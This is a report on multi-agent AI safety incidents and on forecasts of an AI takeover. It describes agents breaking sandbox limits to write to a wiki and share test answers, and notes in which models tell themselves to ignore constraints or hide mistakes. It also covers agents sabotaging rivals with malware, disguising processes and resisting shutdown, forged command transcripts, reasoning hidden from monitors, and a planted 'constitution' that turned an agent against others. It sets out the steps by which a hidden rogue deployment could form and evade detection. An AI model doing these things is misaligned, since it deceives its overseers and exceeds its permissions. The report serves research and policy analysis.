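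Calling the agents "rogue" is accurate if it means that they knowingly exceeded their limits, but misleading if it suggests that they had rejected their task and wanted power for themselves. Better security would have prevented much of the damage, but people cannot rely on an agent that knowingly breaks a rule to finish a task to obey the next rule. Such agents become more dangerous as they get better at finding ways around security, even if their aims stay modest.

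### The German wiki

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a little-known German wiki that anyone could edit and used it to cheat on tests earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks but had kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

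The researchers who found the messages think the agents had a timed task that required looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They found a way to write to the wiki anyway, and used it to share answers and ways to get around their restrictions.

SiliconANGLE reports that the researchers counted about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. If each name belonged to one agent, the wiki had about three times as many participants as the main message board in July, but an agent could have used several names. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure. Anyone can rent computers from Azure, so this alone would have been weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own.

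Attribution is much weaker for most of the other sites volunteers have found. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes activity before and after the dates in the first report, by a group the researchers believe was separate from the one in July. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number of sites with likely agent activity at 14 or more, but much of that activity was unconfirmed and most of it had not been traced to a company. Strange edits on an abandoned website could also come from spammers, people's own agents, or pranksters who had read about the German wiki.

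OpenAI explained that it had traditionally treated misaligned behaviour as a research matter and reported it in research publications. It saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had already documented, and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident affecting two companies. The distinction is understandable, but it meant that the public heard about the attack, the most damaging case, within a day of OpenAI discovering its part in it, and heard about the wiki activity, an earlier warning, only because outsiders found it.

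### OpenAI's September reports

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduces the system along with six reports on behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports. Two of them concern messages between agents.

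In one case, agents used the package store to exchange progress reports and requests for help. One agent found notes from others who all thought their task was impossible. It called this "significant evidence" and concluded that its own answer was probably incomplete too. The agent may have been right, but if the others were copies of the same model, they could all have made the same mistake. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than the agent assumed. The silence of 1,200 similar agents is weaker evidence than it seems for the same reason.

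In the other case, agents had instructions to use only files on their own computers. They could not open one another's files, so they shared files by uploading them to public websites. This channel did not depend on any weakness in the package store. The July agents also had channels besides their main board. They exchanged messages through the labels on stored files and through requests for web pages with invented names, and they shared files on outside services. Closing one channel would not have stopped them from communicating.

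Two more of the reports describe notes that models wrote for their own later work. While training a then-unreleased version of its Astra model, OpenAI found 27 notes in which the model told itself to disregard its usual constraints. In one, it wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient". Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, considered such notes relatively infrequent but still worth investigating. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes, including "Be transparent only if asked," advising its future self to conceal mistakes.

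The content of these notes is more worrying than the exam answers on the wiki because it is directed against oversight. A note that one run leaves for another can spread an attitude as easily as an answer. But the note matters only if a later run reads it and behaves differently as a result, and a model can write a declaration of independence without acting on it, as many agents did on Moltbook.

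### Whether July was a single accident

The attack on Hugging Face was exceptional, but several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agents that regained control of the package store on 19 July ran on a different research model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so more than one model exceeded its limits.

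The known cases are not independent. Most of the confirmed ones come from one company, whose models share training methods and sometimes ran on the same systems. The July model and the one that entered the package store after it could even read the same leftover notes. Ten incidents with a common cause are weaker evidence about other companies' agents than two incidents from companies that train their models differently.

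Some signs point to a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. *More than Independent* describes forbidden sharing in the wiki game, which shows that such a channel can emerge without OpenAI's faulty package store or a large hacking test. To estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how many agents could have communicated but did not.

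Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that as AI systems become more capable, their agents will increasingly find ways to create communication systems and form groups. He also worries that this will make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals of their own. The cases since May support his first prediction better than his second. On the wiki and the July message board, the agents were mostly trying to do well on tests that people had set them, and communicating helped them break the rules to do so.

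## The Claude agents that fought one another

The OpenAI agents that cooperated in July had similar tasks, and one agent's success did not harm the others. A month later, Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes an experiment where only one of three agents could succeed. The agents, which were copies of Claude models, soon began sabotaging one another.

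### Three agents and one program

The researchers ran three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a program written in Python, and each agent had to convert it to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Only one version could end up in use, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work. The agents had no warning that others were working on the same program. The researchers let them run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

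According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, each agent suspected sabotage when another version replaced the one it had just installed. Anthropic found that all the models it tested quickly assumed the others were getting in their way on purpose. They were wrong, because every agent was only following its instructions.

The agents then began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and released malware that copied itself. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. An instance of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against the prospect of an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

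### How the fights ended

Some fights ended when one agent locked the others out, and others when all but one gave up. In some, all three agents agreed to a truce. The rest were still going when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many successful truces, the agents removed their malicious software, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in. Some apologised, including an instance of Opus 4.8 that wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had hidden.

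The 98% figure comes from 120 runs, so chance alone could move it by only a few percentage points. But it measures only how the fights ended, and Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

The agents' tasks alone do not easily explain those late truces. An agent that cares only about getting its own version installed has a one-in-three chance in a fair contest among three, so it should use force whenever force is more likely than that to work. Once it has locked out both rivals, it has practically won and has no reason to let them back in. The Mythos agents that did so may have learned in training to be considerate, expected a person to disapprove, or suspected a test. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

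### Whether rivalry would prevent an alliance against people

Drexler expects AI systems with opposed tasks to keep one another in check. The Claude agents are some evidence for this view. They were copies of one model, the kind of group he considers most likely to collude, yet opposed tasks were enough to set them against one another.

Copies of one model also split over cheating in a Google DeepMind experiment. Import AI describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 maths problems under instructions not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the agents pushed back against the cheats without being asked, while 62% never noticed the cheating. One objector checked the group's shared library of proofs, worked out what had happened, and warned three others that they had been "swindled".

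None of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board reported the July attack to a person. The DeepMind agents may have been quicker to object because cheating hurt them directly. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an answer, so cheats took problems away from honest agents. The two groups also ran on different models with different instructions, so competition may be only part of the explanation. The DeepMind agents that objected had no means of stopping the cheats.

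Agents that fight because their tasks conflict can cooperate when the tasks change. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Mythos 5 coordinated without permission with copies of themselves in other test runs, using public code repositories. In another setting, the same model fought its copies over incompatible jobs.

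Rival agents can also make deals. In several of Anthropic's runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to find which language gave the program the best performance. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and accepted the result, abandoning their users' instructions.

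Yudkowsky's side of the debate predicts bargains of this kind, such as two AIs tossing a coin for the universe instead of fighting over it. These agents were fighting only over a program and had no plan to exclude people from anything important, but they settled among themselves whose instructions would count. When agents agree to a truce, call a person and wait, people still make that decision. If future models become better at making deals without calling anyone, rivalry between them will protect people less.

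### How a fight can weaken human control

Agents that fight one another can also cause people to lose control. Suppose the accounting firm tells one agent to keep every client record for seven years and another to delete old records to save space. Each agent finds the other undoing its work and revokes the other's access. By morning, both have set up programs that restart whenever anything shuts them down. Those programs would restart even if the manager shut them down, and an agent with administrator rights could also lock out the manager's account.

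This would be a coordination risk, since neither agent wants power over the firm. Oversight would fail even though the agents share no aim. The manager could probably recover by switching off the computers and restoring the records, so this would be a control lapse. Recovery would be harder at a hospital or power company, where switching everything off could do serious harm.

Anthropic deliberately created the conflict in its experiment, so the results do not show how often such fights happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, describes unplanned fighting among agents that were supposed to solve maths problems separately. A fault sometimes started them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could use an outside service. Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for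 example by giving their programs misleading names or launching decoys.

Some of these agents mistook the other agents' attacks for the work of a safety filter, which they thought was reading their reasoning and shutting down their programs because of particular words. They tried to hide their reasoning from it by switching to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic found only this one case in its monitoring of the model's internal use and describes the phenomenon as very rare. A simple notice that other agents were using the folder might have prevented it.

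### Whether talking would help

Anthropic does not describe giving the three programming agents a way to message one another. The agents made their truces through text files and the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Communication was evidently part of how they made peace, but the researchers varied only the model, not the means of communication. A model that is more willing to compromise may also be more likely to leave a note. To measure the effect of communication, researchers would have to compare groups given a shared forum from the start with groups that had none.

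Anthropic's other experiments suggest that the effect would depend on the agents' goals. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does.

| Task | Could agents exchange messages? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a queue for computing jobs | No | In one run, agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 |
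| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | All agents chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time |
| Selling the same goods | Yes, in private | By the third round, the sellers had agreed on minimum prices |
| Selling the same goods | No | The sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny |

The agents in the queue would all have benefited from a simple rule for taking turns, so a forum where they could agree on one might have helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages did not prevent betrayal. Among the sellers, a private channel helped the agents cooperate at their customers' expense.

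Agents also have to share the right information. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which of two people to hire. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that favored the right one were split among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The programming agents had a similar problem, because each needed to know the others' instructions.

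*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary disagreements between different people's agents, such as over a shared budget or a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users in four settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

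The researchers fixed more of the failed food orders by blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages than by simply rerunning the task. A message channel helps little if agents act before reading it. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. The programming agents had neither, so even exchanging all their instructions would not have settled whose version should win.

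### Bad instructions and shared mistakes

Communication can also spread problems among agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat platform and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents used OpenClaw, the program most Moltbook agents use. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with freely available weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

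One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including a day on which Ash should get other agents to shut down. Ash complied and sent another agent a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server to enforce a list of banned members that the researcher had added.

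Ash then shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, though no one had told it to. If Jarvis had adopted the constitution too, the researcher could have influenced both agents by editing one document. A more obvious attack failed. When a different researcher asked an agent to broadcast a message containing hidden instructions, the agent decoded the message and refused. The constitution may have worked better because it looked like a set of rules that Ash had helped write.

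Agents can reinforce one another's mistakes even when they reach the right answer. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they relied on confirmation from the chat account, and an impostor controlling it would have given the same confirmation. Each then treated the other's agreement as extra evidence, though it added little because both had relied on the same check.

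The same habit of sharing sometimes made the agents safer. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that the researcher's request looked like an attempt to learn about their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, and people prompted most of what the agents did, so these cases show what can happen but not how often.

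### Who is responsible

In another case, an agent disabled its own email system after someone other than its owner asked it to protect a secret. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted its access, the developers of OpenClaw, or the company that trained the model. They argue that responsibility becomes even harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

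If Jarvis had followed a rule in the constitution and deleted its owner's files, the owner would have had to trace the deletion to the constitution, then to Ash and the person who had edited that document. Neither owner had asked either agent to delete anything. Until somebody worked this out, stopping Jarvis would have left Ash free to pass the same document to others.

In Anthropic's experiment, each of the three instructions was reasonable by itself, and the harm came from giving them all at once. Some agents had disguised their programs as a rival's, so an investigator who trusted the programs' names might have stopped the wrong agent. Shapira and colleagues see verifiable agent identities as one of the foundations of accountability. Such identities would help in a case like this, but people would still have to decide who is liable for the harm when two owners' reasonable instructions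 conflict.

### Channels that people can supervise

A company that runs several agents could tell each one who else is working on the same system, give the agents a shared place to explain their instructions, and name a person to settle conflicts. Import AI suggests that shared communication infrastructure would also make agents easier to observe and control, since they tend to improvise channels when they aren't given any.

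Large groups of agents can work together under such conditions. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe 1,000 Claude agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. However, those agents all had the same goal, so their success does not show that the arrangement would settle a conflict between agents with incompatible goals.

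Training agents to get along has its own risks. Anderson warns that agents trained only to cooperate may give up their own task too readily when a group asks them to, which makes large-scale collusion more likely. But after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

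## Forecasts that coordinated agents could take over

Neither the July attack nor the fights among Claude agents left any agent with power that people could not take back. In the following weeks, Ajeya Cotra and Dario Amodei warned that this might soon change. Cotra, a METR researcher who studies how people could lose control of AI, had helped investigate the attack. She described a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described a swarm of agents seizing computers across the internet.

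### What Cotra predicted

In late August 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog that the incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She meant how far agents' behavior had progressed, not the probability of a takeover. She started from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, such as a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on cheats that took longer to develop than any one agent's run, and some were falsifying the records of their actions. Cotra thought this was more than halfway to agents that would take over an AI company and then go further.

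Even if coordinated agents were more than halfway to being able to take over, the remaining steps might be much harder than the earlier ones.

In her narrower, dated forecast, Cotra thinks the leading agents will probably be able to establish a hidden and lasting rogue deployment within six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The accounting firm would have a small one if an agent had scheduled an extra nightly job disguised as a backup. The deployment would be robust if it survived the manager's attempts to find and delete it.

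After questions from readers, Cotra expanded her post on 30 August. The six months refer to agents' ability to establish a rogue deployment, not to a takeover. Agents would also have to want one, and she thought another change in their behaviour as large as the last could make them try very hard. She called the rest of the route to a takeover plausible.

The idea is older than the July incident. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that AI agents might sabotage safety work and create an "unauthorized internal deployment" on a developer's own servers. In February and March 2026, METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to do this. It concluded that they plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Six months later, Cotra predicted that agents would soon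 be able to make such a deployment last.

### The route through an AI company

The route to takeover begins with a group of agents that keeps running, unnoticed, on the company's computers. Each agent's run eventually ends, so the group needs a memory that outlasts its members, which messages can provide. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra recounts an example from OpenAI's report. In July, agents rewrote impossible target programs to make them solvable, but investigators did not see them get the test to load the new versions. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the earlier messages, built on that work and succeeded.

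Messages cannot supply computing power, so the group would have to take it from the company, though it might not need much. If the company hypothetically ran 100,000 agents at a time, a hidden group of 100 would add only 0.1% to the load.

Next, the group draws in newer and more capable models. Messages can help it recruit, as they did in July, when other agents pressed an agent called EARLY[big] to give up its run for an experiment. EARLY[big] still had a large budget for its own task. It hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero because it had seen a forbidden answer. But nearly all the agents on the board ran on the same model, and a newer model with different training or more to lose might ignore such a request or report it. To make newer models reliably loyal, the group would probably have to interfere with their training, which requires access as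 well as persuasion.

The group then weakens the systems meant to find it, and agents can gain a lot by dividing up this work. In July, an agent called GSTX[big] posted a way to run a hidden command before the one that appeared in its transcript. More than a dozen agents helped improve the method until they could run almost any command while the transcript showed a different one. The investigators found such forgeries in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts. But the agents did not alter their written reasoning, so anyone who read it could see what they were planning.

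Messages also make secrecy harder, because each one is evidence and each recruit might inform on the others. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of discovering the group in any given week. The group then has about a 26% chance of staying hidden for half a year, but only about a 0.5% chance of staying hidden for two years. If it weakens security enough to cut the weekly risk to 0.5%, its chance of lasting two years rises to about 59%. The longer the group needs to stay hidden, the more it depends on weakening security early.

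In the fourth link, the company hands more and more of its research and operations to AI systems that the group has compromised. The group could then influence how the company builds future models and eventually control the company itself. Communication makes handing over work more tempting, because agents that work well together can take on larger projects. However, people decide how much to hand over, and they could keep some tasks for themselves, such as approving changes to security systems.

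Finally, governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems, which could let the group seize what Cotra calls hard power. Messages cannot supply soldiers, weapons or factories, so people would have to connect AI systems to these or obey the agents' orders. If an army used systems from several companies, a group inside one company would control only some of those systems, unless it could persuade or break into the others.

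Communication therefore helps most with the first three links. The last two depend more on how much people entrust to AI, much as in the production web, which requires no conspiracy. Closing unsanctioned channels would make the early links harder to achieve, but similar models might still undermine security in the same way without exchanging messages.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack. He argued that a swarm with greater capabilities but a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that such agents might be only 6–12 months away from being able to seize "the entire internet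 with a persistent botnet", which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, often without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to send spam or to overwhelm websites with traffic. Taking over the internet in this sense would mean controlling a very large number of the computers connected to it.

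If agents infected computers on a large scale, it would be a disaster, but the agents would not rule people. A botnet that shut down a hospital's computers would have no way to arrest its staff. People would still have governments, police and armies, and could disconnect or replace infected machines. If the agents kept reinfecting the machines and removing them became extremely expensive or disruptive, this could count as a loss of control. To take over, the agents would have to use their control of computers to make people keep obeying them, for example by threatening to cut off a city's electricity whenever officials tried to remove them.

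Agents could message one another to share a working attack as soon as one found it, and to divide up targets. When the July agents opened a route into Hugging Face, coordinators told some to hold back while others used it, to avoid interfering with one another. Attackers already send commands to ordinary botnets, so the new danger would come mostly from agents that can find new weaknesses and adapt when defenders respond. Those abilities depend on the agents' skill as well as their communication.

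Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, agreed within hours that companies need to pace the development of AI. Altman was endorsing the remedy, and the post that Franzen quotes does not mention a botnet or a period of 6–12 months.

### What security experts dispute

Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that many security experts doubted a swarm could take over the whole internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called it nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

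Others replied that agents would not need to break into every network separately. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said they could have a global impact by compromising just a few widely used software providers. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) recalls a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm in 2024 that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial companies. Franzen cites a Reuters report that in May OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public collection of software packages that others rely on, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages.

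These examples support Amodei's fear of very expensive damage more than they support his phrase "the entire internet". The 2024 failure spread widely, but nobody was trying to keep it going. A persistent botnet would have to survive while companies around the world worked to remove it.

The most practical objection concerns computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the smartest current models need massive data centres and that few places could host them. He said he would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected people's devices. Running an AI swarm, by contrast, means continually paying for models and computing power, or getting them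 from a company that can cut off access. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, thinks agents could escape their developer's control by running on computers where the developer "can't unplug" them. They might rent these computers from a cloud company with money obtained online, or hack into hardware without its owners noticing.

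Both sides may be right about different parts of such an attack. A few hundred agents in a data centre could write ordinary malicious software and direct millions of infected devices that run it, without running a large model on each device. That would greatly reduce the computing power they needed, but they would still depend on the data centre to keep them running. If defenders shut it down, the infected devices could go on doing harm, but no agents would be left to adapt the attack.

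This objection is weaker against Cotra's route, because the agents stay inside an AI company that already has the data centres and keeps paying for them. Their main problem is hiding from the company, which can inspect its own computers. Agents that escape to outside hardware avoid that inspection but lose easy access to computing power.

Some critics think the July incident is weak evidence of what agents would do under better security. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the sandboxes were "extremely lax" and that training had rewarded the agents for communicating. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the hack a case of negligence. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying on security alone a "losing battle", because agents with the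 same motives would look for holes, and in six months they would be much more capable. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

How long better security would work depends on whether defenders improve as quickly as the agents. Ortutay notes that a large company such as Google can strengthen its defences, while schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to fix their software. An attacker can therefore do serious harm even if the best-defended companies keep up.

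Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people could imagine anything if they did not have to show how it would happen. Sabin likewise observes that Amodei gave few specifics. This is a fair criticism of a warning that specifies a date and a sum of money. Cotra sets out more of the steps, which makes her forecast easier to examine but does not make the later steps more likely.

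### How the links combine

Cotra's scenario has five steps: a hidden group forms, newer models are drawn in, security is weakened, work is handed over, and governments become dependent enough for the group to seize power. She gave no probability for each step, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Two people who both find every step fairly plausible can therefore disagree about the result by a factor of about ten.

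The calculation goes wrong if people estimate each link separately and forget what the links have in common. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI becomes far better at deceiving people, and each link has a 90% chance of holding. In the other, it does not, and each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming should give each link by itself a 50% chance, as in the first example. But the chance that all five hold is now

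0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵,

or about 30%, almost ten times as high.

| Made-up assumptions | Chance that all five links hold |
|---|---|
| Each link 50%, independent | About 3% |
| Each link 80%, independent | About 33% |
| Each link 50% overall, with a shared cause | About 30% |

A link can also make later ones less likely. If a company found a small rogue deployment, it would probably tighten security and give AI agents less work. Forecasters can allow for both effects by estimating how likely each link is if all the earlier ones have held.

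Agents might also try more than once. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, ten independent attempts would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because companies can learn from each attempt they discover, and agents can also learn from earlier attempts if their notes survive.

Shared causes matter just as much for arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on eight linked claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of harm. Suppose three protections each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that one flaw defeats them all, the figure rises to about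 2.1%.

Anthropic acknowledges possible flaws of this kind. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and leave the company too confident about several of the claims at once.

### What METR's reviews found

METR, Cotra's employer, has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right.

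They based this conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that were not in the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

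The review does not contradict Cotra's forecast, because it assessed models from July 2026, while she predicted what agents would be able to do by early 2027. It is good evidence that a takeover by Anthropic's July models was unlikely, but that conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and Cotra expects those limits to disappear. If it relied more on safeguards or alignment, it would hold up better as models improve.

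The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They assessed only Anthropic's models, so the result provides little evidence about OpenAI's research model.

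A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

Automated research matters for the fourth link, in which a company hands over its work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Crossing it would suggest that companies could soon hand a large share of AI development to AI, though not that a catastrophe is close.

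Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

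### What has happened to the dated predictions

Neither forecast's deadline had passed by early December 2026. Cotra's six months end in late February 2027, and Amodei's 6–12 months end between mid-March and mid-September 2027. No swarm has taken over the internet, and no AI company has announced finding a lasting rogue deployment.

This is only weak evidence against Cotra, since the deployment she describes would be hidden. She and Amodei also predicted an ability, which agents could gain and never use. Researchers could test her forecast more directly by asking agents to establish a rogue deployment in a sealed copy of a company's systems while a separate team tried to find and remove it. METR already used findings from a test attack inside Anthropic in its February and March assessment, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. If the new assessment again found that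 agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, Cotra's date would look too early.

Amodei's warning is harder to score because it concerns a swarm that is more capable than the one in July but about as misaligned. If companies make their agents less misaligned in the meantime, such a swarm may never exist, and the warning would go untested. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. He also proposes laws that would require such evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself, though he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. If September 2027 passes without a giant botnet, these measures may have helped, or the danger may never have been as close as he feared.

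## How coordination risks differ from the risk of AI seizing power

Six of the nine cases involve real agents, and none of those agents gained power that people could not take back. The other three are arguments about what agents might do.

| Case | Contact | Common aim | Joint capability | Failure of oversight | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs checking one another (Drexler and Yudkowsky) | Argued only: may not need messages | Argued only: a deal that excludes people | Argued only: passing a harmful design | Argued only: no checker reports | Argued only: AIs divide the world |
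| Private language (Facebook, Emergence AI) | Shown: people set them up to talk | Partly: some explored surviving deletion | Not shown: no comparison with a lone agent | Partly: many unreadable messages | Not shown: researchers kept control |
| Price-fixing sellers | Shown: through prices | Partly: high prices, which suited their owners | Shown: profits neither could earn alone | Partly: each owner sees one seller | Not shown: owners can reset prices |
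| Production web | Argued only: ordinary trade | Not shown: the story needs none | Argued only: running an economy | Argued only: too fast to follow | Argued only: people depend on it |
| Moltbook | Shown: public posts | Not shown: little influence on one another | Not shown: mostly separate posts | Partly: hard to tell agents from people | Not shown: an outage cut off every agent |
| OpenAI's July message board | Shown: about 1,200 agents | Shown: fooling the scorer | Shown: volunteers' experiments | Shown: unnoticed for days | Not shown: OpenAI stopped the runs |
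| German wiki | Shown: thousands of posts | Shown: sharing test answers | Partly: pooled answers | Partly: agents wrote where they should only have read | Not shown: no hold over people |
| Rival Claude agents | Shown: files and notes | Partly: truces after fighting | Not shown: they undid one another's work | Not shown: researchers let the fights run | Not shown: runs ended after four hours |
| Takeover forecasts (Cotra and Amodei) | Argued only: notes left for successors | Argued only: keeping a hidden group alive | Argued only: seizing a company or the internet | Argued only: weakened security | Argued only: control of vital systems |

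The last of the five steps may be much harder than the others, so reaching four of them does not mean that a case came close to a takeover. Some of the harms in the table could also grow very large without bringing a takeover any closer. For example, price-fixing could spread to every market, and the AI sellers would still be unable to stop people from switching them off.

### Harm that no agent wants

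In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a set of files. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent imagined a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file named as if it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and been corrupted, and all dropped their work to recover it. People repeatedly told them there had never been a list, but the agents kept looking.

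Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how agents come to accept such mistakes. Agents summarise their work for one another, and after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, so the next agent cannot tell that it began as a guess. None of the agents in AI Village sought power or hid anything, yet people still struggled to correct them.

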